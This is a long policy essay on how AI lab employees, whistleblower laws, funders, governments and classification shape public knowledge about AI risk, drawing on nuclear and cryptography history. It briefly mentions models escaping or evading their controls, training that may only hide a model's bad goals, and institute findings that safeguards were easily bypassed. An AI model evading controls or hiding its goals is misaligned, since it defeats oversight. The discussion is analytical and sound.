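The day after the report, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Nordot reported that OpenAI had begun changing its exit contract. Vox then published company documents that made his account harder to accept. Altman had signed the papers that set up the holding company for OpenAI's equity on 10 April 2023, and they gave the company broad powers over former employees' stakes. Under a separation letter quoted by mhlakhani (2024), departing staff had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested equity. Other senior executives had signed that letter and the non-disparagement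 agreement. Altman's signature doesn't prove that he read or remembered every clause, but the threat was clearly more than a junior lawyer's mistake.

The threat could keep former employees quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out. Because the agreement was secret, outsiders also could not tell from the number of public critics how many former employees would have criticised the company if they had been free to speak.

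On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of frontier labs responded with an open letter. In it, Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked companies to accept four principles:

- Companies would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
- Staff and former staff could raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
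- They could also raise them in public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
- Companies would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The last principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee who is wrong about a danger could do lasting damage by publishing information that can't be recalled. The signatories reduced this problem by agreeing that, once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should use it before going public, but this leaves open who decides whether the process is adequate.

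The signatures also illustrate the problem. All four signatories who worked at OpenAI at the time withheld their names. The only current employee to give his name was Neel Nanda, at Google DeepMind.

OpenAI no longer threatens employees' vested equity, but an employer can still dismiss someone who raises concerns. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, not for her objections. She denies the allegation. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and neither can most colleagues deciding whether to raise their own concerns.

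### What whistleblower laws protect

Whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing people for certain disclosures. Most were written for reports of lawbreaking, but a company could build a dangerous system without breaking any law, so they are poorly suited to warnings about existential risk.

California passed SB 53, a law on the safety of the most capable AI models, in September 2025. In Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. He tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley and a Democratic colleague had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The European Union has had a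 general whistleblower directive since 2019, and its AI Act extends the directive to people who report breaches of the Act.

| | California's SB 53 | Proposed federal act | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | All employees for breaches of law, but only those who work on critical safety risks for catastrophic dangers | Current and former employees and contractors | Workers, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work |
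| What they may disclose | Breaches of law, and specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk | Breaches of federal law, failures to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, and security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act |
| To whom | California's Attorney General, federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers and certain colleagues | The employer, public authorities and, in limited cases, the public |

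SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk narrowly. According to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, the definition covers only models that are foreseeably likely to contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

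Extinction would pass the threshold for deaths, but a specific danger is hard to show beforehand. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that people may stay silent because they can't calculate how much harm a new kind of system would do. The law requires only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, so an employee who saw a particular model evade its controls might qualify for protection. Someone who thinks the industry as a whole is on course to cause human extinction within ten years would find it much harder to name a specific danger.

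As LawAI explains, SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risks, and any employee may report a breach of the law. Sayidali and colleagues overlook this when they write that SB 53 protects safety disclosures only when the risk reaches the catastrophic threshold. An employee who knows that a company is misleading the public about its safety measures can tell the Attorney General. But the public may never learn of the report, so the false claim could go uncorrected in the wider debate.

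SB 53's whistleblower protections exclude contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models for dangerous behaviour. Early drafts of the bill included them, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The penalty for punishing a whistleblower is at most $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002 per cent of the $500 million in annual revenue that makes a company a "large" developer. A company that loses a retaliation lawsuit could owe much more in damages.

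The federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would give people stronger remedies. A successful whistleblower could get their job back, along with twice the lost pay and compensation for legal costs. No contract could remove these rights, and an employer could not insist on private arbitration. But the bill refers to a failure to respond appropriately to a danger, not to the danger alone, so an employee who thinks a company is doing its best against a danger nobody knows how to control might not be covered.

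The procedure would also be slow for people on work visas. A dismissed employee would first complain to the Secretary of Labor and could go to court if there was no decision after 180 days. An H-1B holder can usually stay in the United States for only 60 days after losing a job.

Neither American measure protects a general opinion posted in public. Jacob Coxon, for example, addressed his warning to everyone on X and later said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. If Anthropic had dismissed a current employee for the same post, SB 53 would probably not have protected them, because the public is not among its permitted recipients. The federal bill has the same limit. The EU directive protects some public disclosures, for example when authorities have failed to act on a report or the danger is imminent, but the information must concern a breach of EU law. Other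 employment laws protect some political and collective speech, but an employee could not be sure beforehand that they would cover a particular post.

One reason for this limit is that an official can investigate a report that a company hid a failed test, but not a belief about the next ten years. Companies may also need to dismiss a spokesperson who keeps contradicting them. Still, the limit leaves staff who want to tell the public they fear extinction dependent mainly on what their employer will tolerate.

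### Coxon's equity and the employees' letter

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first equity would have vested. He told Axios (*Scoop*) that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". The equity could have been very valuable, because Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion, according to Nolan (2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

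Giving up that money is good evidence that Coxon was sincere, though not that he was right. He kept his equity in OpenAI, a previous employer, so he still has a financial interest in the industry. That would give him a reason to praise OpenAI or stay quiet about it, but he did neither.

He had also taken part in a much more cautious public statement, the letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. In it, employees of competing frontier labs asked the American government to support tools for pacing AI development and called for an international effort to develop them. The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes a policy specialist who had talked to many signatories and said they wanted the option of slowing down, with outside support when the time came.

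*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list as it stood that day, with 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Coxon and Hubinger both signed, as did Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Within days the total passed 1,300.

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces an estimate that the letter's signatories made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of the staff at Google's AI operation. The staff totals come from LinkedIn and include people in sales and recruitment, so the share among researchers may be much higher. People who did not sign may have disagreed with the letter or been busy that week.

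OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why it is hard for one company to slow down alone. It risks losing customers and staff to competitors, so each company may keep racing even if all would prefer a slower pace. They could slow down together only under a verifiable agreement. The companies could therefore have endorsed the letter sincerely, but they also gave up very little by doing so, since it committed them to nothing immediate.

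Signing was also much safer for employees than it had been in 2024. The letter criticised no company, and Anthropic's chief executive had signed it. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, or nearly a quarter, withheld their names. The list doesn't include their reasons, but some may have feared their employers, while others may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers online or trouble with a future visa application.

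The letter never mentions extinction. Nate Soares called this "softpedaling", in a complaint that thezvi quotes at length. Soares's best example is the phrase "address emerging risks". A reader may think it refers to models that break out of test environments, while some signatories may mean machines that replace humanity. Thezvi agrees that the ambiguity was deliberate but defends it, arguing that fewer important people would have signed a blunter letter.

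Both are probably right, but the compromise limits what the public can learn from the letter. It is strong evidence that many insiders worry about the speed of AI development, but it doesn't show how many of them think extinction is likely. The organisers could have had both breadth and clarity by asking each signatory for an anonymous estimate of the risk and publishing the spread of answers.

### Whether extinction warnings are marketing

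Some critics think warnings of existential risk serve AI companies. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that monitors automated decision-making, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, while AI companies point to a huge future danger. He says this makes present harms look small and suggests that only the people who build AI can control it.

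Kayser-Bril's main evidence is the order of events. Elon Musk and other executives signed the March 2023 call for a pause, but none of them paused. European politicians were then negotiating the AI Act, with discrimination and deepfakes among their concerns. That September, the President of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the May statement on extinction and praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed. He says she later pushed to weaken much of the Act. He thinks it unlikely that the executives agreed on this strategy in secret, and more likely that they noticed the story worked.

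The history does not fully fit this account. Kayser-Bril writes that American government documents from around 2016 never listed societal collapse among the risks of AI, but the White House's October 2016 report on the future of AI described a scenario in which machines escape control and humans go extinct. The report concluded that such fears should have little effect on policy at the time. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic never signed the call for a pause, so they can't have broken a promise to stop. If the companies hoped that talk of extinction would spare them regulation, they did not fully succeed, because the final AI Act, passed in 2024, imposes extra duties on developers of the most capable general models that were not in the Commission's 2021 proposal.

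Kayser-Bril's suspicion still has some support. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had privately lobbied European officials to soften parts of the Act while Altman was publicly calling for AI regulation. A company can consistently want one rule and oppose another, but the episode is a good reason to compare companies' public statements with their private lobbying.

The American debate after Coxon's resignation offers mixed evidence on Kayser-Bril's argument. In the opinion article *Americans Are Raising the Alarm on AI Harms*, Blackburn (2026), a Republican senator from Tennessee, began with Coxon's warning about extinction and went on to argue for laws on child safety, deepfakes, copyright and the electricity costs of data centres. She used the warning to draw attention to present harms, the opposite of what Kayser-Bril's argument predicts.

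Other senators were discussing a bill that would require companies to show they were taking reasonable precautions and let the government test their products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Those duties would burden the companies, but the bill would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, which companies facing many different state laws might welcome. The same warning could therefore lead to some rules being tightened and others loosened.

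Another claim is that warnings help sell AI, because a machine that could end the world must be very powerful. The technology newsletter Big Technology argues in reply that warnings would be a massive failure as marketing, because they lead politicians to call for hearings and for pauses in building data centres. This happens just when OpenAI and Anthropic need fast growth to justify their valuations and sell shares. AI-related shares did fall around the world on 14 September 2026, after leaders of large AI companies called for slower development.

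That fall only partly supports the reply. Investors were reacting to calls for a slowdown, and a warning without such a call might have had a different effect. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had yet sold shares to the public, so the fall reflected investors' views of other companies. A warning might also attract customers while frightening investors, and the overall effect is unknown.

Who is speaking also matters. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence is poor advertising for the company, as is his colleague Samuel Marks's statement that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems. An executive's claim that a new model is almost too powerful to release is much better publicity, so it deserves more suspicion.

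Internal messages and lobbying records would help separate sincere warnings from strategic ones. Internal messages would be the most useful, because executives who use extinction only as a sales story would have little reason to worry about it in private. The leaked exit papers show how documents can be used to test a public statement. Lobbying records would be especially helpful if they showed a company supporting rules that would cost it more than its competitors, or opposing measures it recommends in speeches.

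Disclosures to investors may provide another test. Nolan notes that both companies will have to disclose their risks in a prospectus before they sell shares, and a company can face legal action for misleading investors. Lawyers tend to list every danger they can think of, so a mention of extinction would show little, but leaving it out after years of public warnings would be harder to explain.

A company's sincere concerns and its commercial interests can also favor the same policy. Willison (2026) reports that, in a dispute over models that anyone can download, Anthropic called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. Anthropic warned that authoritarian governments might build models more powerful than American ones. If that danger is real, a crackdown could reduce it, while also protecting Anthropic's products from cheap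 imitation. Knowing Anthropic's motive would not settle whether the policy is wise.

On present evidence, marketing is a poor explanation for why employees like Coxon and Hubinger say they fear extinction, though it may better explain which policies their companies support.

### What people gain by leaving and speaking

Employees who resign with a warning have their own incentives. Big Technology lists podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at groups that campaign against AI companies. These rewards may go mainly to people who give dramatic warnings, since a careful account of mixed evidence is unlikely to sell a book. But the rewards are uncertain, and an employee deciding whether to resign would have to weigh them against a large salary and equity.

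Who chooses to speak may distort public impressions of employees' views more than exaggeration does. An employee who leaves out of fear about AI has a reason to announce it, while one who thinks the danger is small and leaves for a better job rarely writes a post saying so. Exit agreements have the opposite effect because they silence critics. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the number of public resignations is a poor guide to what employees think. A regular anonymous survey run by someone outside the companies, with the same questions for staff and recent leavers, would be a much better guide.

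### Who pays for research, campaigns and journalism

Much of the money for safety research outside companies comes from a few donors. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million in 2025 for technical research on AI safety. The foundation also funds Transformer, whose article on insularity shows that a funded outlet can publish things the foundation's allies would dislike, but one article can't show how often editors avoid such subjects. Because there are so few donors, researchers who think the whole approach is mistaken have few other places to apply for funding.

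Industry donors have spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that favours light regulation of AI, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. An allied group planned a $10 million advertising campaign. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

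These sums are a poor measure of influence because they cover different purposes and periods, but they do show that AI companies and their investors are paying for both sides of the argument about regulation. That is evidence against the view that the industry has a single strategy. It also lets critics say that Anthropic is buying rules to suit itself. Readers can judge Anthropic's proposals better by asking which companies the rules would bind and how much they would cost each one.

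To reach mass audiences, the Future of Life Institute has offered funding to people who make videos and podcasts about the dangers of AI. A creator who accepts this money may believe everything they say, but viewers can take the payment into account only if the creator discloses it in the video. The same applies to anyone the industry pays to praise AI.

Companies can also make criticism expensive. In 2025, during its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed documents from several non-profit groups that had criticised it, including Encode, which had campaigned for SB 53, and the Midas Project, a small watchdog group. OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics. That was a fair question in the lawsuit, but the demands went beyond it. Even a group with nothing to hide has to pay a lawyer to answer a subpoena, so a small organisation may reasonably decide not to criticise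 a company again.

Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, publicly objected to the subpoenas and said that doing so might put his career at risk. He was still listed at OpenAI when he signed "Pacing the Frontier" nine months later. His case shows that an insider can criticise the company and stay, although a junior employee on a work visa might not be able to count on the same outcome.

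## How government involvement changes what the public can know

Government involvement can increase or reduce what the public knows, depending on its form. A government can order a company to publish test results that the company would rather keep private. It can also make speaking a crime, whereas a company can discourage its employees from speaking by threatening their money. The table compares five forms of involvement. Several can involve classification, in which a government legally restricts information to people it has cleared (investigated and judged trustworthy).

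| Form of involvement | What the public may lose | What the public may gain | Who can then take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-run or nationalised project | Capabilities, safety results and internal disputes | Budgets and hearings, if the legislature insists | Mostly people with clearances |
| Defence contract | How the military uses a model | The contract's existence and some of its terms | The company, the military and some legislators |
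| Testing by a public institute | Details of dangerous abilities, and anything the developer gave in confidence | Results from testers who don't work for the developer | Anyone, but only on the published results |
| Disclosure law | Little, although some reports go only to officials | Safety plans, test summaries and reports of accidents | Anyone, for the public part |
| Parliamentary inquiry | Little, apart from evidence heard in private | Letters, documents and testimony | Invited witnesses, then anyone who reads the record |

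### Proposals for a national project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, the secret American effort that built the first atomic bombs. Its goal would be to win the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at every kind of mental work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines the most extreme version, in which the American government directly controls all AGI development. The government might not need to buy the companies. The Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and compel firms to accept defence contracts, so the government could perhaps claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. It is unclear whether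 the Act allows this without approval from Congress or the courts.

Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls on the American left to expropriate the AI companies, which he considers a danger to people's lives, jobs and freedom. Adam Thierer argues against government control in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), saying that calls for central control accompany every major technological revolution. Public ownership alone would not determine what the public can see, because a publicly owned laboratory could publish its results, as a weather service does, or keep them secret, as a weapons laboratory does.

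Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who refused to sign its exit agreement, argues against secrecy in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He guesses that a new capability typically exists inside a company for three to nine months before the public hears of it. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to lengthen that delay for fear of a public backlash, faster competitors and a forced shutdown. He expects them to tell the White House, though, and a president who already knows the secret will probably regard a whistleblower as a traitor, whereas one who first learns it from the whistleblower might close the project.

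From then on, officials would have their own reasons to protect the secret, and every outside expert they consulted could leak it. A few dozen people would have to judge whether the system was aligned. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their worries to take seriously and which fixes were worth making. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a misaligned system that this group believes to be aligned. Even if the system were aligned, the same few people would have unprecedented power.

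Classification would make this worse by dividing the critics. Scientists who accept a clearance could examine the evidence but couldn't say in public what is wrong with it, while those who refuse one could speak freely, but officials could answer that they haven't seen the evidence. Journalists would have almost nobody to ask except the officials in charge.

Kokotajlo once thought the opposite, that openness would intensify the race and help whoever took the most risks with safety to win. He now thinks the race is happening anyway, and that China's government will find out about an American project whether or not Americans do. He says the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. That is nearly right. Soviet spies were working inside the project and most members of Congress knew nothing about it, but in 1944 the Secretary of War told a few congressional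 leaders about the bomb because he needed money for it.

He does not want companies to publish everything, and would keep model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, away from terrorists. His proposals include a public leaderboard of what unreleased models can do and a public "safety case", a document explaining why the company thinks it is not endangering people. Employees could criticise the safety case online without asking permission. At least 10,000 outside researchers would also get monitored access to the models the company uses internally.

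Kokotajlo estimates that such measures would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into checking for misalignment. The lower end is more believable. If 30 insiders work on the problem full time and 10,000 outsiders each give it one hour of a 40-hour week, there are 333 times as many outsiders, but they do the work of 250 full-time researchers, about eight times as much as the insiders. Counting hours may still understate what outsiders add, since they don't depend on the company for their jobs and are more likely to try something the insiders have dismissed.

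Kokotajlo's argument is weakest on American competitors. Chinese intelligence may already know what a laboratory has achieved, but a competing company in San Francisco may not. A published score could show that company which line of research works, or persuade its investors to pay for more computers. Kokotajlo replies that rivals are already racing about as hard as they can. This may be true of the leading companies but less true of those further behind. He says he is not confident in his conclusions, and even less confident in any particular list of policies.

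### Replies to the case against centralization

Companies already keep secrets, but a national project would replace several secretive organisations with one. Competing companies have reasons to find fault with each other's claims, and an employee who loses faith in one company can move to another. Leaking classified information can also lead to prison, whereas someone who leaks a company's memo may lose a job or a lawsuit.

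Supporters of a state project can also argue that governments, unlike companies, answer to legislatures. Congress can refuse money and question officials under oath, and members with access to secrets can correct a bad decision. This may satisfy the fourth criterion, that debate should inform decisions. It doesn't satisfy the third, that outsiders should have enough information to take part, because members can't tell voters what they learn in closed hearings. Members also can't ask about programmes they don't know exist.

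Drawing on interviews with experts, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests ways to make a centralized project safer, without taking a position on whether centralization is a good idea. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each large increase in training, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Staff could raise safety concerns through a dissent channel that had to resolve the dispute, and a representative would speak for them to keep them anonymous. Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to forbid training a new model. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint.

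These measures would probably help the people in charge find mistakes, but outsiders would learn little from most of them, because they carry information up to the leadership or between teams. One model for the emergency channel is CRITIC, a system for urgent intelligence that alerts the president but not the public. It began in 1959 and within a year cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

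Some information, such as a model's working instructions for making a pathogen, is dangerous to publish. Officials can usually publish the finding without those details, for instance by reporting how often a model succeeded at a task and how the testers judged success. But the officials who decide what is too dangerous to publish can also use that power to hide embarrassing information, and outsiders cannot tell why something was withheld.

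Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, want a large national programme without the secrecy. They argue that secret, militarised development would increase public suspicion of AI, as the link with weapons did for nuclear power, even though they say nuclear power has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years. Their preferred model is the Apollo programme, a public, civilian effort that cost about the same share of national income as the Manhattan Project, roughly 0.4 per cent a year.

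They measure success by trust, because people who trust AI will adopt it, but a good debate sometimes has to lower trust. Apollo was also less open than its reputation suggests. After three astronauts died in a fire during a test in January 1967, Senator Walter Mondale revealed that NASA had earlier written a harsh internal review of the company that built their spacecraft, and that Congress had not seen it. Still, Apollo supports a moderate version of their argument. Because the programme was unclassified, a senator could raise the review at a public hearing, and newspapers could print what he said.

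### What secrecy did to the debate about nuclear weapons

Some Manhattan Project scientists tried to start a debate before anyone used the bomb. On 11 June 1945, seven of them at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, finished a report to the Secretary of War. They argued that Soviet scientists could repeat America's work within a few years, however well America kept it secret, and that a surprise attack on Japan would make an arms race harder to prevent. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. Five days later, four senior scientists who advised the government responded to the general idea of a demonstration, saying they could propose none likely to end the war.

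In July Leo Szilard, one of the seven, gathered 69 other signatures on a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after hearing the terms in detail. Szilard sent it through official channels, as security rules required, and it almost certainly did not reach Truman before the attack on Hiroshima on 6 August.

The laboratory also polled 150 of its scientists that month. Only 15 per cent wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective. The most popular answer, with 46 per cent, was a "military demonstration in Japan" followed by a new chance to surrender. Some readers took this to mean an attack on a city, while others took it to mean a harmless explosion. Open discussion would probably have exposed the ambiguity within a day.

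This history supports much of what Kokotajlo fears. Scientists inside the project disagreed and could send their views upwards, but the officials they criticised controlled the channel. The public could not read even a censored version of the Franck report until May 1946, and the petition stayed out of view for more than a decade. The report's forecast was good, as the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, with help from its spies.

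The debate opened quickly after Hiroshima. Within a week, the government published a long account of the project's science that left out how to build a bomb. The scientists went to Washington to oppose a bill that would have given the military a large role in atomic energy, and they helped win civilian control in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. In December 1945, the Chicago group started what became the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, where specialists argued about arms control in language other people could follow.

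The same Act created a category called "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing their nuclear material or using that material for power, unless officials decided that publication was safe. Lawyers came to call such information "born secret" because the restriction applied as soon as somebody had the idea, even someone who had never worked for the government. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission had 3,000 copies of *Scientific American* destroyed over an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe, although the facts the Commission objected to had already appeared elsewhere.

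In 1979 the government tested the rule in court. Howard Morland, a journalist without a security clearance, had pieced together roughly how a hydrogen bomb works from unclassified sources and interviews. *The Progressive*, a magazine, planned to print his article to show that secrecy was stifling debate about nuclear weapons. A federal judge stopped publication in March, fearing that wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war. The magazine's lawyers could see secret evidence that they couldn't discuss with their clients. In September, after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, the government abandoned the case, and the magazine published the article.

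Classification did not end public argument about nuclear strategy. In 1960 Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, published a book arguing that the United States could survive a nuclear war, although he calculated that one might kill 160 million Americans. James Newman could object to Kahn's morals without knowing how a warhead worked. In a disgusted review, which Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* recalls, he called the book "a moral tract on mass murder".

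Outsiders could also collect some evidence themselves. In 1958, while officials were reassuring people about radioactive fallout from weapons tests, scientists and volunteers in St Louis began collecting children's milk teeth. They showed that the teeth contained rising amounts of strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions.

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. The two cases differ in what the public can know without access to secrets, and this makes secrecy about AI more worrying. After Hiroshima, nobody doubted that the bomb could destroy a city, so citizens could debate its use without knowing its design. People still disagree about whether superintelligence is a danger, and much of the relevant evidence is technical, such as whether a training method removes a model's bad goals or only hides them.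 If a government classified those results, it would withhold evidence about the main question. Outsiders could measure nuclear fallout in children's milk teeth, but they could not collect similar evidence from a model that nobody outside the project can use.

In other respects AI is harder to keep secret. The government created most knowledge of bomb design inside its own laboratories, while AI researchers have published for decades and companies sell access to their models. A government could classify the newest methods but could hardly make secret what thousands of engineers already know. Classification might also fail to stop foreign spies. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that China's government is stealing model weights from American companies, which would give it fuller access to frontier models than the American government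 has.

### The attempt to restrict cryptography

Attempts to keep academic research on cryptography (the science of codes) secret failed in the 1970s. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, had little academic competition until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two strangers to communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. In 1977 an NSA employee wrote to a professional society of engineers, warning that presenting such work at an international meeting might break the rules on exporting arms. Hellman presented his group's work anyway. The next year the government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, but withdrew the order after protests.

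The NSA's director then looked for a compromise. In 1981 a committee of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the agency before publication. The agency could ask for changes but could not block publication. Davida, a committee member, dissented. Academic cryptography still grew into the field that now protects bank payments and private messages.

A later episode shows what a few cleared reviewers can miss. In 1993 the government promoted a chip that would encrypt telephone calls while letting officials decode them with a warrant. It kept the cipher secret but let five outside experts inspect it, and they judged it strong. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories who was free to attack any part of the system, found that users could defeat the officials' access and keep the encryption. This did not contradict the experts' judgment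 of the cipher, because the flaw was in a part of the system they had not reviewed.

Cryptographers have a special reason to publish. A good code should stay secure even when an attacker knows everything about it except the key, so criticism makes the codes people use stronger. Publishing a new way to make AI more capable, however, may only spread the capability. Tests of whether a safety method works are more like codes, since developers rely on them and need to know their faults. Freedom to publish would also help less in AI, because a cryptographer can attack a cipher with an ordinary computer, while researchers studying the most capable AI need a company or government to give them access.

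### Classified tests and an unpublished framework

The clearest American step towards classification so far is in model testing. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' ability to carry out advanced cyberattacks. The head of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

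Officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but, as Just Security points out, the details of the process stay classified. A researcher might learn that a model had crossed the threshold without learning where it is. Some secrecy is sensible, since developers could train their models on published test questions. The order also does not restrict private research. It covers cyberattacks rather than alignment, and under its terms nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing of new models. Frazier, who had proposed something similar, called this part "conspicuously hands-off".

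The government was more secretive about the rules. In August officials told a handful of companies that they would not publish the framework implementing the order but planned a public event to promote it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Companies that had not been briefed might not volunteer, because they didn't know what they would be volunteering for. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework says it does not restrict open models after their release. On 13 October the text was still unpublished, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic facts that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers. Test questions may need protection, but it is hard to see how knowing which models face a review would help an attacker.

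Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the scheme is voluntary in name only. Its publisher, the Center for American Progress, is a think tank critical of the administration. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. But both models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). Outside researchers who had been studying them had to stop.

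Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It got approval for a broad launch on 8 July. All this does not strictly contradict the executive order, though Conner calls it a stark contradiction. The order says only that its own section on AI models creates no licensing power, and the export controls came from other law. But Conner is right about the pressure, because a company that has watched a competitor lose its product for 18 days will find it hard to refuse a government request.

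The pressure could also affect what companies say. In October Emil Michael, a senior defence official, vowed to use export controls and other powers against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. A company that depends on officials to release its products has a reason not to criticise those officials, and may hesitate to publish a safety result that would alarm them. Nobody has shown that this has happened, and it would be difficult to show because companies seldom disclose what they decided not to say.

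Defence contracts create a similar dependence. When a company supplies AI for classified systems, its safety researchers may not be able to discuss how the military uses it. The public learns more when the company and the government are in dispute. Since February 2026 the Defense Department has been in a legal dispute with Anthropic, which had tried to negotiate the terms of such a contract, and the administration has sought to designate the company a "supply chain risk". OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems around the same time. The Anthropic dispute made the disagreement over terms public and put arguments before federal courts, where outsiders can usually read at least some of the filings.

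### What public institutes can test and publish

Government testing can give the debate evidence from people who have no AI product to sell. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests models before their release, with the developers' consent. In May 2024 it reported that all five models it had examined were highly vulnerable to simple tricks for getting round their safeguards. It did not name the models, so the public could not tell whose safeguards were weakest. Six months later the institute and its American counterpart published results for a named model, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Testers could routinely get round its safeguards too.

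People worried about extinction can cite such findings as evidence that developers do not control their models, while sceptics can cite them to show how far a model falls short of what a takeover would require. Because the institute states the task and the success rate, the two sides can argue about what a result means instead of whether it happened.

The arrangement depends on access that others can withdraw. In September 2026 the American government asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that an American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems first.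 If a model can find weaknesses in government computers, that is a reasonable motive for a delay but doesn't justify an indefinite refusal.

Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, saying that only a set of American organisations could use it. The institute's director disclosed the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee, and added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts this as one of two times within a month that Anthropic declined to submit a model. An institute publishes nothing about a model it never sees, so without the letter, a reader might have taken the institute's silence on Mythos 5.1 as a sign that it had found no problem.

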